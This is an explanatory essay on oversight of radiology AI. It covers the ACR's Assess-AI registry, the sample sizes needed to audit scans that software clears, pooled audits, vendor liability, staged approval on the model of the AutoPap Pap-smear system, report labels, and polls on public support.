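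Coombs and colleagues expect most of the staff time to go into launching the software and handling changes such as a scanner upgrade or a new software version. A small hospital has to go through the same launch and changes as a large one, but has fewer scans to spread the cost over. A free tool could help a little. The American College of Radiology (ACR) says its online catalogue of AI products now has a calculator that predicts a product's errors from how common the disease is among a hospital's patients. But this prediction can't show whether the software works badly with the hospital's old scanner.

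Larger practices may struggle too. In a December 2026 interview summarised by Hall, Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners was still discussing whether private practices can monitor AI effectively.

### What the Assess-AI registry can detect

The College's registry, Assess-AI, does some of the monitoring for its members. Suppose software checks a head CT scan for bleeding. A program at the hospital removes the patient's identity and sends the registry the software's result, the radiologist's report and details of the scan. A language model determines whether the radiologist reported a bleed. The registry counts how often the software and the radiologist agree, and compares the hospital with national figures and similar hospitals. When the software and the radiologist disagree, hospital staff can open the scan and find out which result was correct.

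The service covers 12 uses, including brain bleeds, blood clots in the lungs and collapsed lungs. It costs $1,500 for a practice with up to five radiologists and five sites, and $12,500 for the largest groups, plus a one-time registration fee of $500, according to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*. Even if the $1,500 is due every year, a practice that reads 5,000 scans a year would pay 30 cents a scan. Connecting the hospital's systems is harder. In a February letter to the US health department, ACR (2026) complains that AI products connect so poorly with hospital record systems that monitoring is "cumbersome and costly".

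The registry should detect sudden changes well, such as a drop in agreement after a scanner upgrade. But agreement doesn't measure accuracy, so it can rise while care gets worse. Suppose the software misses 5 brain bleeds in 1,000 scans and makes no other mistakes. Radiologists who look carefully find all 5, so the registry records 99.5% agreement. If they come to trust the software and find only 2, agreement rises to 99.8%, and 3 patients have a bleed that nobody reported.

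The College calls the findings that the language model extracts from a report "surrogate ground truth", because the model infers them and no radiologist has labelled the scan for the registry. Under rule-out, radiologists would not report on the scans the software cleared, so the registry would have nothing to compare with the software's result. Drafting tools cause a different problem, because the final report starts as the software's text. In July 2026 the College was still working on a way to assess these tools.

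Software can also check other software. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* describes a group of independent models that examine the same scan as a commercial bleed detector and estimate how far to trust its result, without needing a human report. The researchers tested the method on 2,919 scans. But models that learned from similar scans may miss the same bleeds, so their agreement can't replace a radiologist's check. The method would be more useful for choosing which scans a radiologist should check.

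None of these methods measures whether a radiologist examined the scan before signing a draft. A hospital could test this by planting old scans with known disease and a wrong draft among the day's work, and removing them before anyone acted on the reports. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. Twenty planted drafts would usually reveal the fall in catch rate from 80% to 30% in the earlier example, since a careful radiologist would catch about 16 and a careless one about 6.

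### Auditing the scans nobody read

When radiologists read every scan, hospitals can find mistakes by comparing reports. Nash and colleagues point out that this is no longer possible for scans that software reports alone. They doubt that hospitals can rely on reports of harm instead, because staff report few incidents involving medical devices. They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that software classified as normal.

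The difficulty is the number of scans. Suppose the software is wrong about a share *p* of the scans it clears. The chance of finding no miss in *n* randomly chosen scans is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

This probability falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So if *n* audited scans contain no misses, the hospital can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*. The table applies this bound to a small hospital where software clears 2,400 scans a year.

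| Miss rate to rule out | Audits needed, with no miss found | Time if it audits 10% | Time if it re-reads them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 months | 6–7 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 12.5 years | 15 months |
| 3 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 42 years | 4 years |
| 0.45 in 10,000 | 67,000 | 278 years | 28 years |

The last row is the rate of extra misses at which patients began to be worse off in the first worked example. No small hospital could show on its own that its software stayed below that rate, even if it gave up all the savings and re-read every scan.

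Real audits would take longer, because even good software makes mistakes. Software that misses 1 in 10,000 has a third of the miss rate targeted in the third row, but it still has a 63% chance of at least one miss in 10,000 audits. To show a rate below 3 in 10,000, the hospital would need about 15,800 audits in total after one miss, or about 21,000 after two. If the auditing radiologists catch only 80% of the software's misses, 10,000 audits that find no misses show a rate below 3.75 in 10,000 rather than 3.

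A small audit is still worth doing because it can detect a serious fault. If the software started wrongly clearing one scan in 20, a hospital that audits 240 scans a year would have a 95% chance of finding a miss within three months. The audit could also supply the normal scans that Nash and colleagues want back on radiologists' lists to keep their judgment sharp. If those scans carry no label, the radiologist doesn't know which ones are part of the audit and has no reason to expect them to be normal.

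American laboratories have used an audit of this kind for decades. Technicians examine Pap smears, which are samples of cells from the cervix, and federal rules require a second look at at least 10% of those they call negative. Wadsworth Center's *CYPA comments 2015* (2015), from New York State's public health laboratory, explains that the choice must take account of available patient information, such as earlier results, so the sample isn't purely random. Including more high-risk patients finds more mistakes per audit, but 3/*n* then no longer gives the miss rate for everyone. A radiology department could audit one random sample to estimate the rate and another of risky cases, such as smokers with a cough, to find mistakes.

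The rule for Pap smears exempts laboratories with only one person, since nobody else is there to recheck the slides. A hospital without a radiologist on site has the same problem, but it can send digital scans to a radiologist elsewhere. If it sends them during the day, each read costs far less than the $400 in the example of a small hospital at night.

### Pooling the audits

One hospital of this size would need 42 years to reach 10,000 audits if it audited a tenth of its cleared scans. Together, 42 such hospitals would get there in one year, and 420 would take about five weeks. Speed matters because a new version of the software makes the old audits much less useful, and a vendor is likely to release many versions in 42 years.

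Pooling can also hide a problem at one hospital. Suppose the software misses nothing at 41 hospitals but is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears at the last one, perhaps because of an unusual scanner. That hospital's 240 audits would find two or three misses, but the pooled rate would be about 2 in 10,000, which looks fine. So the registry would also have to report each hospital's results separately. That hospital has a 91% chance of finding at least one miss in a year, so somebody should investigate every miss.

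The College's registry could presumably do this without much change, because an audited scan has the radiologist's report that Assess-AI needs. Hospitals would also have to use the same definition of "normal", and the registry would have to separate results by version and threshold. A pooled audit measures how often the software is wrong, so estimating the extra misses *d* would also require knowing how often radiologists are wrong about similar scans.

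### Who should pay for checking?

At $20 a read, auditing a tenth of the cleared scans costs a tenth of the fees that the hospital avoided. That is cheap, but a hospital that pays for audits from a fixed budget still saves money by doing fewer. If Medicare or another payer funded audit reads separately, the hospital would not save money by skipping them. The Medicare codes for AI described earlier cover the use of software but not audits of it.

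In its letter, the College asks more broadly for payment to recognise the time radiologists spend checking and interpreting AI results, and to depend on whether the AI improves quality, efficiency or patients' health. It argues that AI often adds to radiologists' work at first. This is believable for detection software, but most measurements of drafting tools found time savings of 15% to 31%. A general fee for validation could therefore pay radiologists more for work that takes them less time. Medicare would also find it hard to tell a careful check from a quick signature. Audit reads are easier to pay for, because the payer can specify how many it wants and compare the results with the software's.

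Hospitals could also use contracts to make vendors share the cost of mistakes. The hospital in the first worked example bore only a tenth of the $400,000 harm from each miss. If the vendor covered the full harm from 3 extra misses per 10,000 scans, it would need to charge another $120 a scan, and a radiologist at $20 a scan would be cheaper. The vendor should pay only for misses above the normal human rate. Otherwise it would pay for every miss while radiologists paid for few of theirs, and a hospital might reject software more accurate than people.

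Such a contract would be hard to enforce. A 10% audit finds about a tenth of the misses, so the vendor would have to pay $4 million for each one found to cover the harm from all of them. Few software companies would sign such terms, and a small one would go bankrupt after a bad year. Refunding fees is more realistic but gives the vendor much less reason to be careful. The closest existing example is LumineticsCore, a retina test for which the maker has accepted liability.

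Other contract terms would cost vendors little. The College points out that no standard determines who must handle updates, keep records and respond to incidents for AI that isn't a regulated medical device. A contract can require notice before each new version, access to the software's records and a way to return to the old version. A small hospital has little bargaining power, so it would do better to buy as part of a group.

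### Who should decide how much review is enough?

Radiologists who are paid per read benefit from too much review, and hospitals on fixed budgets benefit from too little. An independent body could resist both incentives. In a worked example by Fooken and colleagues, such a body leaves patients better off as long as AI use is at least half of what would be best for them. If AI use is lower than that, requiring some unneeded reads can be worthwhile to win radiologists' support.

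The College is a poor candidate to set the requirement. It represents the people who would do the reviews, wrote the draft law requiring them, and runs the registry and the badge. It now plans a full accreditation programme, based on the practice parameter, and wants the health department to encourage such schemes. But it has the expertise to inspect hospitals. In mammography, the FDA sets the standards, and bodies that it approves, including the College, accredit the centres. The same arrangement could work for AI if the FDA or another public body decided how many reads and audits patients need. Medicare is less suitable because it pays for the reads.

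### Autonomy in stages

Pap smears also provide an American precedent for letting a machine work alone. The FDA first approved NeoPath's AutoPap, a system that examined slides automatically, in September 1995 for quality control only, according to Medtech Insight's *In Brief* (1996). AutoPap rechecked slides that a person had already called negative, so at worst it missed a mistake that person had already made.

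NeoPath then asked for approval to use the system before any person had looked at the slides. Citeline's *In Brief* reports that the FDA's advisory panel rejected the request in September 1996, and that the company later submitted data from about 31,500 slides collected as patients were tested. The FDA approved the new use in 1998, after a study at five laboratories in which AutoPap reduced both missed disease and false alarms, according to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*.

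Even then, the machine could clear no more than a quarter of slides without human review. It also had to select at least 15% for a second human review, and laboratories couldn't use it on slides they had marked as high-risk. This is close to rule-out in radiology, but with a cap on how much the machine could clear. The precedent suits screening better than emergency scans, because cervical cancer usually develops slowly and women return for another test, while a patient with a missed brain bleed may not get another chance at diagnosis.

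A radiology product could go through similar stages, first running silently, then giving provisional results that a radiologist checks within a day, as in Singapore's clinics, and finally clearing some scans on its own, with heavy auditing. The vendor would pay for the early studies and the hospital for the later checks.

Permission to use the software should come with written conditions for withdrawing it. The practice parameter recommends that practices consider such stop rules, but its examples, such as a persistently high rate of rejected results, concern only children's scans. For software working alone, a change in the share of scans it clears is a useful warning sign that staff can track without a radiologist. If the share jumps from its normal 45% to 55%, the change would be obvious after about 500 scans, or five weeks at the small hospital. The patients may have changed rather than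 the software, but either would be a reason to have people read the scans until the cause was found.

Withdrawing the software works only if someone is available to read the scans instead. A hospital that has let its radiology contract lapse can't return to human reading immediately. Under the parameter, practices should plan for working without AI during an outage. A hospital using autonomous software would need a much larger version of that plan, such as a standby contract with a reading company. The standby fee would reduce the savings, but without such a backup the hospital would probably keep using software it had reason to distrust.

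### Labels and the right to ask for a radiologist

Nash and colleagues want reports written by AI alone to carry a label. A label costs almost nothing and addresses the danger that the treating doctor will assume a radiologist has considered the patient's history. In their proposed system, that doctor can also ask a radiologist to look at the scan. If a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss has an X-ray labelled "normal, not seen by a radiologist", the doctor has a good reason to ask.

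A label is less informative when a radiologist has signed an AI draft, because nobody can tell from "reviewed by a radiologist" how careful the review was. Hospitals could provide more information by publishing their audit results and how often radiologists change the drafts. In its letter, the College supports standards for telling patients about AI where the risk justifies it. ACR also notes that Pennsylvania's House of Representatives has passed a bill on AI in health care that emphasises transparency and physician oversight.

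Nash and colleagues would also let patients opt out of autonomous reporting. If 5% opt out and the hospital pays for the human reads, the cost averages $1 per patient at the price given earlier. If patients have to pay, the safeguard mainly protects those who can afford it. Unconscious patients can't opt out, and patients at a hospital with no radiologist may wait a long time for a remote one. Giving the treating doctor the same right would protect more people, because the doctor can better judge when a normal result doesn't fit the patient.

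### Where the figures on public support come from

It is hard to predict how many patients would opt out. Nash and colleagues report that 80% of people support AI in radiology and only 5% endorse autonomous AI. Their reference leads to a 2023 journal article, but the figures come from a December 2024 poll published in the Royal College of Radiologists' *The Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025). The pollster, J.L. Partners, asked 1,021 adults in Great Britain which view was closest to their own.

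| View | Share |
|---|---|
| The radiologist examines the scan, with AI as a tool | 39% |
| AI works independently, and a doctor checks its results afterwards | 36% |
| Doctors examine scans without AI | 13% |
| AI works independently, without radiologists' input | 5% |
| Don't know | 7% |

The 80% is the sum of the three answers that involve AI, including the 5%. The poll covered the general public rather than patients, and people with a long-term illness were less comfortable with AI in health care than healthy people were. It also didn't mention audits or offer a choice like rule-out, in which AI reports some scans alone and radiologists read the rest.

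Doubts about what AI can do don't fully explain the 5%. In the same poll, 47% thought AI could already analyse scans in place of a radiologist. Many of these people must have wanted a doctor involved anyway.

Surveys of patients point the same way. Maclean, Aniq and colleagues (2026), in *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, questioned 162 outpatients having scans at a London hospital network in 2023 and early 2024. Of these, 64% thought health care should use AI, but 50% would not trust a computer to make medical decisions, while 23% would. Maclean and colleagues report strong opposition to autonomous AI, based largely on the 71% who thought doctors should be responsible when AI is used. But a patient could want a doctor to be responsible and still accept that doctors do not read every normal scan. In a larger Irish survey reported by Silverberg,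 patients were generally positive about AI but overwhelmingly wanted radiologists to stay closely involved.

These answers are a good reason to tell patients when software reads scans alone. They are weaker evidence of what patients would choose in practice, because the published questions didn't include a choice between a result from software today and one from a radiologist in three weeks.
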